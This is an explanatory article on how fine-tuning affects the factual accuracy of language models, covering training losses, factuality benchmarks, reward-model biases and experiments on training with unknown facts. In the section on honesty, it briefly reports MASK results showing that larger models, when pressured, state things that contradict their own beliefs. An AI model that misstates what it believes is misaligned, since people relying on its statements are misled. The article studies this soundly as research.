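# Fine-tuning language models for factuality

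## What fine-tuning for factuality is

Fine-tuning for factuality is extra training meant to make a language model state fewer falsehoods. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that a larger share of its claims is true even when it looks nothing up. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reported that biographies from their trained version of Meta's Llama-2 had a 58% lower rate of factual errors than those from Meta's own chat version. Later methods also reported gains, but when Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five of them on the same model in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, they found almost no significant improvement over that starting model. Understanding how both results can be honest requires knowing what the training changes and what the scores measure.

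### From text predictor to assistant

In pre-training, developers split a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust a neural network's weights so that it gives each next token a higher probability. The result is a language model called a base model. Its parametric knowledge, the facts it can produce from its weights alone, comes mostly from this stage. But a base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

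Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes that. Trainers collect prompts with a target answer for each and train the model to reproduce the targets. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the quantity they minimise is the negative log-probability of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next target token, given the prompt and the answer so far. If the target is the single token "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6, and training changes the weights much more. The sum usually covers only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. Lambert notes that the loss is otherwise the same as in pre-training, with different data and smaller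 steps. For OLMo 2, an open model, the peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment) was 0.0003 in pre-training and 0.00001 in SFT.

This formula has no term for truth. If the target were "Rome", the same calculation would push the model towards "Rome". Even when the data are accurate, the loss can favour the less factual of two models. Tian and colleagues imagine a model that, when asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, nearly always replies "idk, probably Paris?". The model is nearly always right, but its loss is very high whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, will probably have a lower loss, because it gives at least some probability to whatever answer appears in the data.

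Target answers also teach the model how to answer while requiring it to produce particular factual claims, as Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) note in *Stick to What You Know*. For example, a detailed biography used as a target teaches the model the format of a biography, the habit of giving that much detail, and whatever claims the biography makes.

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a broad collection of requests and good answers. It aims to make the model follow instructions, and any gain in accuracy is a by-product. Soon after ChatGPT's release, sets of about 10,000 human-written examples gave the best open results, but Lambert now puts the useful scale at around a million prompts.

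Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The model therefore also learns from answers it should avoid, which are absent from SFT. Work on factuality most often uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which measures the change in both probabilities against a frozen copy of the starting model. Reinforcement learning doesn't use fixed pairs. The model writes answers during training, a program or a second model scores them, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Either approach becomes fine-tuning for factuality when the preference or the score depends on how many of an answer's claims are true.

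### Factuality, honesty and calibration

Factuality is the degree to which a model's claims about the world are true, whereas honesty is the degree to which its statements match its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when the question is neutral and nothing in the prompt rewards a lie. It measures accuracy by comparing the model's beliefs with the truth, and honesty by comparing its statements with its beliefs.

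Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, which is Paris, is again a useful example. Suppose repeated neutral questioning shows either that the model believes he was born in Paris or that it believes he was born in New York. Suppose also that the model names one of these two cities in another conversation.

| | Belief: Paris | Belief: New York |
|---|---|---|
| **Model states "Paris"** | factual and honest | factual, not honest |
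| **Model states "New York"** | neither factual nor honest | honest, not factual |

Both answers in the bottom row are false and count the same on a factuality test, but they need different remedies. Training the model to report its beliefs is enough if it believes Paris, the correct answer, but states New York. If it believes New York, that training would preserve the error.

Accuracy and honesty also diverge in measurements. Ren and colleagues put 27 models under pressure to misstate facts, for instance by asking for a press statement that a true figure would undermine. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Larger models tended to hold more true beliefs but were, if anything, more likely to contradict them. The test works only where a model has a stable belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls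 honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true.

Often the model has no single belief, because it gives some probability to several cities. Calibration is how well such degrees of confidence match the facts. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, measured it in two ways. First, they asked models to state a confidence with each answer. A calibrated model is right on 75% of the questions where it states 75% confidence. Second, they asked each question 100 times and recorded how often the most common answer came up. Across all the questions where that answer appears in 60 of 100 replies, a calibrated model's most common answer should be right 60% of the time. The models consistently overstated their confidence when asked to state it, but for the best of them, OpenAI's o1-preview,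 the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy. A well-calibrated model can still be wrong about many things, but its confidence can be used in place of a fact-checker during training, as in one of the two methods of Tian and colleagues.

### Grading short answers

The simplest factuality tests use questions with one indisputable answer. Wei and colleagues' SimpleQA benchmark has 4,326 of them. A question could enter the set only if two people independently arrived at the same answer and at least one of four replies from OpenAI models was wrong. A language model then grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, when the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct. A reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect, even though the addition is hedged.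 "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Declining to answer for lack of knowledge is called abstention.

Grading each response as correct, incorrect or declined gives two percentages, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and declined only 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of all questions correctly but declined 35%, so it was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted. Which model is more factual depends on whether declining to answer counts against a model. Wei and colleagues combine the two percentages in an F-score, their harmonic mean. They also suggest a score that gives one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention and minus $p$ points for an error. With $p = 9$, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero.

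*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that a model is likely to give because its training text contains them. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes, and graders score separately whether an answer is informative. The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions and both truthful and informative on 21%, compared with 94% and 87% for a human participant. Larger models did worse than smaller ones at the time, but Ren and colleagues report that still larger models have since reversed the trend.

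### Checking long answers claim by claim

A biography can be partly right and partly wrong, and so can a single sentence in it. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. The paper therefore splits each answer into atomic claims, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every claim against Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports, and a model's FActScore is its average score, excluding prompts it declines to answer. ChatGPT scored 58%. Human checking cost about four dollars per biography, so the paper also introduced an automatic version, in which one language model extracts the claims and another judges them against retrieved passages.

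SAFE (2024) extends the idea beyond biographies by checking claims against Google Search. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE extracts the claims, rewrites vague references such as "he" so that each claim stands alone, drops claims it judges irrelevant, and checks the rest. The paper's own measure, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those about a specific event or state of affairs, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. It reads each sentence with its neighbours, so it doesn't need the rewriting step. It then searches for each claim, and a language model decides whether the claim is supported, using up to ten search results. A claim counts as "unsupported" if the results contradict it or leave it open.

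All three measures start from factual precision. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, precision is $P = S/T$. A one-sentence answer can have perfect precision, so SAFE and VeriScore add a term for coverage, the amount of correct information the answer contains. Recall at $K$ compares the supported claims with a fixed number $K$, usually the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under comparison, and F1 at $K$ is the harmonic mean of the two:

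$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

If a hypothetical biography makes 20 claims, 12 of which are supported, and $K$ is 16, then precision is 12/20 = 0.60 and recall is 12/16 = 0.75. F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

### Three ways for precision to rise

Now suppose training raises the precision of this biography from 0.60 to 0.80. The model may have learned new facts, it may correctly state facts it had already learned but used to get wrong, or it may make fewer doubtful claims.

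| Biography | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall at 16 | F1 at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Four errors corrected, through new knowledge or better recall | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Five unsupported claims left out | 15 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Six unsupported and four supported claims left out | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

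Precision is the same in the last three rows, but F1 at $K$ differs, and it is lower for the most cautious biography than for the untrained model's. Neither score distinguishes new knowledge from better recall.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could recall it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They counted the fact as stored if the model completed the passage correctly or answered a question placed at its end. They then asked for the fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions, for example which club hosted the first Oasis gig and which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to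 recall 25–33%. Reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. For strong models and facts of the kind Wikipedia records, there is therefore far more to gain from improving recall than from adding new knowledge. A fact can also be "unknown" in the usual experimental sense, because the model does not produce it when asked repeatedly, and still be stored in its weights.

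Saying less can also raise a score substantially. Becker and colleagues restricted SFT answers to claims that the base model could already recall, and the resulting model's FActScore on 500 biographies rose from 34 to 76. The model declined 252 of the 500 prompts, and their version of the score counts each declined prompt as fully supported. The number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Among the biographies the model did write, precision rose from 36% to 56%. They attribute the higher score to a more conservative response policy.

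Tian and colleagues use a stricter standard. They count correct and incorrect statements separately, and call a result a strict improvement only when the number of correct statements rises and the number of incorrect ones falls. A model cannot meet this standard just by leaving claims out, because that adds no correct statements. It can meet it by learning new facts or by getting better at recalling facts it already learned.

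## How ordinary instruction tuning affects accuracy

Ordinary instruction tuning can fail that standard even when it adds correct statements, because it may add incorrect ones faster. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, measured the effect on Llama-2 70B as a baseline for their own remedy. They fine-tuned the base model on 3,200 instructions with human answers, then ran DPO on pairs of the model's own answers, which the model had ranked by how well they followed the instruction. At each stage, the model wrote biographies of 183 people.

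| Llama-2 70B | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with five examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| After SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |

The training improved helpfulness by the usual test, with a GPT-4 judge preferring the final model to the SFT model on 73% of 805 general requests. But about 70% of the claims that SFT and DPO added to a biography were false. The evidence that SFT reduces accuracy is stronger than the evidence that DPO does, because DPO raised precision from 38.6% to 41.6% on 241 fact-seeking requests from the general test.

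### What an imitated answer asks of the model

SFT trains a model on the claims in its target answers as well as on how to answer, and Becker and colleagues measured how many of those claims a model cannot consistently recall. They split 3,467 crowd-written answers from the Open Assistant dataset into 64,301 claims, of which 39,853 required some factual or procedural knowledge. They then asked a base model five questions about each of these 39,853 claims and sampled two answers per question. Qwen 3 4B could not consistently recall 21% of the claims, and OLMo 3 7B could not consistently recall 19%. Training on the original answers therefore pushes either model to assert thousands of claims that it cannot reliably produce by itself.

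John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley why this might cause hallucination. According to The Decoder, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts formed in pre-training, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If a training example asks for the genre of Star Wars, with the target "Sci-Fi", and the graph contains that fact, the model learns to output something it already has. Another example might ask for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the target "Solo". If the film never appeared in pre-training, the annotator's answer is correct but the graph doesn't contain it, so the model can learn to produce a plausible title even when it lacks the fact.

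Yoav Goldberg (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that when a model is trained to state a fact it doesn't know, it may only memorise that question and answer. This is harmless but of little use, since the training is meant to improve answers to other questions. Or the model may generalise and learn to make things up. Even careful annotators can't avoid this problem, because they don't know which facts the model knows. Conversely, training a model to say "I don't know" to a question it could have answered teaches it to withhold knowledge.

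Both men applied the argument to small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, a cheap and popular method at the time. The small model learns to assert facts that only the larger one could recall. It may also copy the larger model's abstentions on questions it could have answered itself. Developers still use stronger models as teachers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes replacing older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in its instruction data with answers from GPT-4.1. If the imitation argument is right, a teacher with more knowledge could worsen the mismatch between what the two models can recall, even though its answers contain fewer errors.

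Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so it might add the missing fact. That is Goldberg's memorisation case, and later controlled experiments have tested how much each outcome occurs. The second was based on OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, in which SFT models hallucinated less than both the base models and models trained further on human feedback. That comparison counted information invented in tasks such as summarising a supplied text, whereas Goldberg's argument concerns questions that a model must answer from parametric knowledge. He expected SFT to work well when the answer is in the prompt, so the InstructGPT result is weak evidence against him.

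Goldberg concluded that truthful answers require reinforcement learning. A model that writes its own answers and gets low scores for invented ones should eventually learn to rely on what it knows or to abstain. This works only if the score penalises invented answers. Schulman acknowledged that OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted only which of two answers a person would prefer, not how much more correct it was, and that people tend to approve of "what's convincing, what sounds right".

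### What raters and reward models prefer

In most preference training, people, or language models standing in for them, first choose between answers. Developers often train a reward model to predict those choices and then use its scores in reinforcement learning. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what human scores depend on. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. In a regression of the ratings on the errors, refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and a factual error lowered it much less. Training on such ratings encourages a model to guess when it should abstain, as do benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining.

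In a second experiment, hidden instructions made models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. The three researchers checked 300 of the answers for each type of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. This doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness, since better answers may also sound more assertive, but the missed errors suggest that tone distorts judgements of truth.

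It is less clear whether training on human feedback then makes models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary, because the models also differed in other ways.

Reward models have a similar bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the one that led a standard leaderboard. They scored each answer twice, once stated plainly and once after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". If $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one and $U$ the added uncertainty, a sensible reward $r$ for a question within the reward model's ability would satisfy

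$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

All five reward models violated the last inequality by preferring a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer over a wrong one also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was the hedged one. The bias seems fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's activations that separates hedged from plain answers, and removing it significantly weakened the preference in every model.

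The evidence on length is more mixed. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews research showing that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones in training data, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes similar biases towards bullet points and unnecessary jargon. Developers have tried to correct for length, sometimes too strongly. When Fein and colleagues stretched correct answers to school maths problems from about 170 words to 480, an older reward model favoured the longer versions, but several recent ones scored them lower and would sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* also reports that balancing the lengths of answers in the training data more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

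*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models in use today hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. That difference is too small for a reader to tell good answers from bad ones by tone. These figures describe finished models, so they can't show how much of this overconfidence comes from preference training.

### When accuracy rises anyway: OLMo 3

The OLMo 3 models provide the best counter-evidence because their developers published a checkpoint after every training stage. Becker and colleagues had the 7B Instruct model write 500 biographies after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Its FActScore rose from 34.7 to 66.3 and then to 72.4, although the training did not specifically target factuality.

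Much of that rise comes from refusals, which this version of the score counts as fully supported. The model refused to write 9 biographies after SFT, 200 after DPO and 229 after reinforcement learning. The average score of the biographies it did write is the total score minus 100 points for each refusal, divided by the number of remaining prompts. For the final checkpoint, this is (72.4 × 500 − 229 × 100) / 271, or about 49. The last two columns below and the count of unsupported claims are calculated from the published figures.

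| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | FActScore | Score of written biographies | Score if refusals count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 4,638 | about 10,500 | 34.7 | 33.5 | 32.9 |
| After DPO | 200 | 5,230 | about 6,200 | 66.3 | 43.8 | 26.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | about 4,500 | 72.4 | 49.1 | 26.6 |

The extra refusals alone would have raised the score to about 64, even if the biographies the model wrote had stayed as inaccurate as they were after SFT. If each refusal had counted as zero, the score would have fallen. But the model produced slightly more supported claims in total than after SFT and fewer than half as many unsupported ones, so the change over the whole set of prompts is a strict improvement in Tian and colleagues' sense.

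The model could have achieved this without knowing more, by declining to write about obscure people and writing at greater length about well-known ones. Supported claims per written biography roughly doubled, from 9 to 18, which is consistent with this explanation. Other tests showed little or no gain. On WildHalu, a set of 500 entities from fields such as computing, finance and geography, the score rose only from 75.6 to 76.5 and then to 78.4, with few refusals at any stage. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, *Olmo 3* reports 16.5% after SFT, 20.7% after DPO and 14.1% for the final 7B model. More abstention could explain part of the drop, but the figures don't support the idea that reinforcement learning added knowledge.

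It is also unclear why DPO made the model refuse so often. The way the developers built their preference pairs may explain it. In many pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller. If the large model tended to abstain when it lacked information about a person, while the small one produced made-up biographies, the pairs would have taught abstention without any fact-checking. Nobody has tested this. The developers also noticed that the preferred answers were often much longer (by more than 500 tokens in a fifth of the pairs), and they limited the difference to 100 tokens in the conversational data. In the Llama-2 experiment, the pairs came from a single model and rewarded instruction-following, and DPO added more false claims than correct ones. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but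 they show that ordinary preference training has no fixed effect on accuracy. A lot depends on how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones.

### How factuality training differs

In fine-tuning for factuality, developers make that choice deliberately, through the target answers or the preference pairs, but this training also has drawbacks. When Lin, Gao and colleagues ran DPO on factuality pairs alone, the model's biographies had fewer false claims than after ordinary DPO (23.9 instead of 35.0) but also fewer correct ones (19.8 instead of 24.6), and the judge preferred the model on only 41% of general requests. The table compares typical versions of each kind of training, though individual methods vary.

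| | Instruction tuning | Factuality SFT | Factuality preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of answers** | People or a stronger model | The model's own answers, or human answers cut down to what it can recall | Usually several answers from the model itself |
| **Choice of prompts** | A broad mix, including chat, maths, code and safety | Mainly requests for facts; other prompts can keep their original answers | Requests for facts, such as biographies |
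| **Signal optimised** | Probability of the target answer, whether or not the model knows its claims | The same, but with targets chosen to suit the model's knowledge | Probability of the more factual answer relative to the less factual one |
| **Typical side effect** | More detail, with more false claims alongside the correct ones | Less coverage and sometimes more refusals | Shorter, less detailed answers and weaker instruction-following if used alone |

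## What happens when training answers contain facts the model does not know

Schulman and Goldberg predicted that a model trained to state facts it doesn't know would either memorise them or learn to make things up. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this under controlled conditions. The model memorised the new facts slowly, and as it did so, it started to give wrong answers about other facts it had known.

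### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

To find out which facts a model already knows, Gekhman and colleagues tested the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, with questions from EntityQuestions. This dataset contains short questions made from Wikidata entries, on topics such as birthplaces, capitals and record labels. Their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), puts each question in ten different prompts, each of which starts with four solved questions of the same type. For each prompt, the model generates one greedy answer, taking the most probable token at each step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. This gives 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

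| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of 81,700 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HighlyKnown** | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| **MaybeKnown** | Some correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 25% |
| **WeaklyKnown** | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
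| **Unknown** | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 34% |

The first three categories count as Known. "Unknown" means only that the model did not produce the answer in any of 170 attempts, but the label predicts behaviour well. After fine-tuning on other facts, no version of the model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. Exact matching is a little too strict. The researchers checked 100 answers that it had rejected and found that 10 were paraphrases or differed from the reference only in their level of detail.

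### Slow to learn, and harmful once learned

Each training set had 6,142 questions and answers covering the same mix of 12 types of fact, but the share of Unknown examples varied from set to set. Training ran for 50 epochs (passes through the set), by which point the model reproduced every training answer. Gekhman and colleagues compared this final state, which they call convergence, with early stopping. Early stopping keeps the version that scores best on a separate set of questions, which in these runs was usually the version after 5 to 10 epochs.

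At early stopping, the model had learned most of the Known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples and training on the rest gave almost the same accuracy, so they had done little harm by then. But at convergence, each mixed set produced a worse model than its Known examples did alone, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Models trained only on Known examples lost very little accuracy between early stopping and convergence, so long training alone did not cause the damage.

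The researchers then fitted a linear regression to the results after every epoch. If $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far, test accuracy in per cent is roughly

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

For a training set that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 = 40.55% once the model has learned all of the Known half and none of the Unknown half. Learning the Unknown half too lowers this by 8.3 × 0.5 = 4.15 points, to 36.4%. The real model scored 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at convergence, so the formula is more than two points too low both times but gets the size of the drop almost exactly right. It is less accurate for a model that has learned a set of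 only Unknown facts, giving 28.6% when the measured figure was 25.8%.

That last model had scored 37.5% at early stopping, so it lost nearly 12 points by continuing to train. Most of the loss came from the facts the base model had known best. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, while accuracy on Unknown ones rose from 0.6% to 3.2%. Learning 6,142 new facts therefore made the model much worse at recalling old ones and gave it almost no new knowledge beyond the training set.

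Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training data. As the share of Unknown examples rose, accuracy dropped by up to 6 points on seven such types, including who founded an organisation and who wrote a book, compared with up to 14 points on the trained types. The regression for these questions showed the same pattern with smaller coefficients (3.2 for Known and −3.0 for Unknown).

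### Why the best-known facts are not the best training data

Gekhman and colleagues trained a model on each category of facts separately, and on a set with the categories in their natural proportions. The comparison tests whether training only on HighlyKnown facts is safest, as one might expect if Unknown facts do harm.

| Training examples | Accuracy at early stopping | Accuracy at convergence | HighlyKnown questions at convergence | MaybeKnown questions at convergence |
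|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 36.6% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% | 61.7% |

MaybeKnown examples gave the best result, 3.1 points above HighlyKnown examples at early stopping. Weighting each category by its share of the test set shows that about 2.5 of those points came from MaybeKnown questions, where accuracy was 69.9% instead of 60.1%. Both models answered over 98% of the HighlyKnown questions correctly, so they had almost no room to improve on those. Examples that a model already answers correctly under every prompt probably give it little practice at recalling uncertain facts. The natural mix did as well as MaybeKnown examples alone at early stopping, which suggests that a training set needs some MaybeKnown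 examples but can also include other kinds. With further training, the mix did worse than MaybeKnown examples alone, probably because it also contained WeaklyKnown and Unknown examples.

Training on half-known facts has also worked best in other models. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted facts into five levels by how often a base model completed them correctly, then trained five Llama models on each level for one epoch. With 1,920 examples, Llama 3 8B averaged 57.5% after training on facts it had completed correctly 25–50% of the time, 53.9% after training on the facts it knew best, and 45.5% after training on those it had never got right. The order was the same for the 70B model. Whichever level the examples came from, the models did best with only 240 of them, and some did up to 14% worse with 1,920.

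Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, tried to take the idea further by training in stages, hoping that each stage would make more facts learnable in the next. They first fine-tuned a model on MaybeKnown facts only, then ran SliCK again on the whole training pool. Some facts left out of the first stage were now MaybeKnown, so in the second stage they trained on all the MaybeKnown facts, together with a fifth of the HighlyKnown facts to prevent forgetting.

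The gains were small. Qwen2 7B went from 29.93% before training to 32.98% after the first stage and 33.80% after the second, and further rounds left it at 33.79%. Llama 3 8B went from 31.55% to 39.16% and then 39.59%. Chance may also explain much of the apparent movement between categories. After the first stage, 6,821 WeaklyKnown or Unknown facts had become MaybeKnown for Qwen2, but 5,285 facts made the same move when Li and colleagues tested the untrained model twice. Training seems to have had some effect, since another 3,618 facts moved straight to HighlyKnown and none did so in the repeat test. Still, nearly all of the improvement came from the first stage, which is the recipe Gekhman and colleagues had already found to work best. For longer answers, Becker and colleagues remove unfamiliar claims instead of saving them for later.

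### How far the result extends

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model, because sorting the whole dataset took more than 15 million model answers. They also tested only short answers, which are easy to mark. Filtering a set of biographies the same way would first require a method for deciding whether a model knows each claim in a long text.

A third limit is that they use "hallucination" more narrowly than usual, to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before fine-tuning. They measure it indirectly, through test accuracy. They reason that fine-tuning can't teach the model the Unknown test facts, because training and test facts don't overlap, so any difference in accuracy between two fine-tuned models must come mostly from facts that the base model knew. This reasoning is sound, but test accuracy can't be used to distinguish a fact the model has lost from one it merely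 fails to recall. It is also a poor measure of the invented answers that worried Schulman, because the model gets nearly all Unknown questions wrong however it is trained, so accuracy on them has almost no room to fall.

Later experiments have removed some of these limits. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment with three open models and measured forgetting directly, on held-out HighlyKnown facts. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epochs, then fell to 78% as it learned the Unknown ones. When it was trained without the Unknown facts, its accuracy stayed at about 96%. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B ended 11–12 points below the same models trained without Unknown facts. Losses were larger on MaybeKnown facts,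 at 18–21 points across the three models. The two studies share an author, so this is not a fully independent replication, but it makes it very unlikely that the effect is specific to PaLM 2.

One result from the same experiment complicates the case for filtering. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained only on HighlyKnown facts, its accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones dropped from around 16% to 4–5%, whereas training on the mixed set with Unknown facts left it at about 14%. Training only on facts a model knows well may make it harder for the model to recall facts it knows weakly.

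Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people so that they would not have to estimate what a model knows. Each person had a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. The researchers taught a model about 2,000 of these people through further pre-training, so the other 1,000 were certain to be new to it. (Gekhman and colleagues had rejected invented facts because they were concerned that a model might treat them differently from real ones.) After three epochs of fine-tuning on data in which one type of fact, such as university, was entirely new and the other three were familiar, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half.

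The overall share of new facts did not reliably predict how much accuracy fell. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the examples of one type with new facts. Accuracy declined slowly at first when they kept the remaining familiar examples of that type, but even a small number of new facts did severe harm when they removed those examples. Training order also mattered. When 80% of the examples were new, placing the familiar 20% at the end brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts, while shuffling all the examples worked less well.

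### Frequency shock

The effect of a training answer depends on how often it appears, as well as on whether the model knows the fact. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023) found that models pick up these frequencies during fine-tuning. In their example, a pre-trained model correctly completes "Marat Makhmutov was born in" with "Moscow", but completes it with "Baku" after fine-tuning on a set of birthplaces in which each city appears five times. Baku is much rarer than Moscow in ordinary text, so equal numbers teach the model to expect it far too often. Kazemi and colleagues call this effect frequency shock. A fine-tuned model gives too many answers that are more common in the training set than in ordinary text, and too few that are less common.

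They tested Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model on three pairs of training and test sets. The figures show how often its top answer was correct.

| Training and test answers | No fine-tuning, no examples | No fine-tuning, examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar frequencies | 35.2% | 47.0% | 51.9% | 53.4% |
| Mostly the same answers, different frequencies | 35.2% | 42.8% | 43.6% | 47.2% |
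| No answers in common | 19.5% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 26.7% |

Fine-tuning helped a lot when answers had the same frequencies in the training and test sets, and did harm when the two sets shared no answers. In the middle case, all answers to a given type of question appeared equally often in the training set. The fine-tuned model then named ten rare cities, such as Tirana and Parma, six times as often as before fine-tuning, and its accuracy when it named one of them fell from 47.9% to 14.4%.

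The first remedy was to mix ordinary pre-training exercises into the fine-tuning, at a ratio of 15 to 1. The second was to average the fine-tuned model's scores for each answer with those of the original model, which was prompted with examples. Together they raised average accuracy by 12.4% relative to plain fine-tuning. But where the sets had no answers in common, prompting the original model worked just as well without training.

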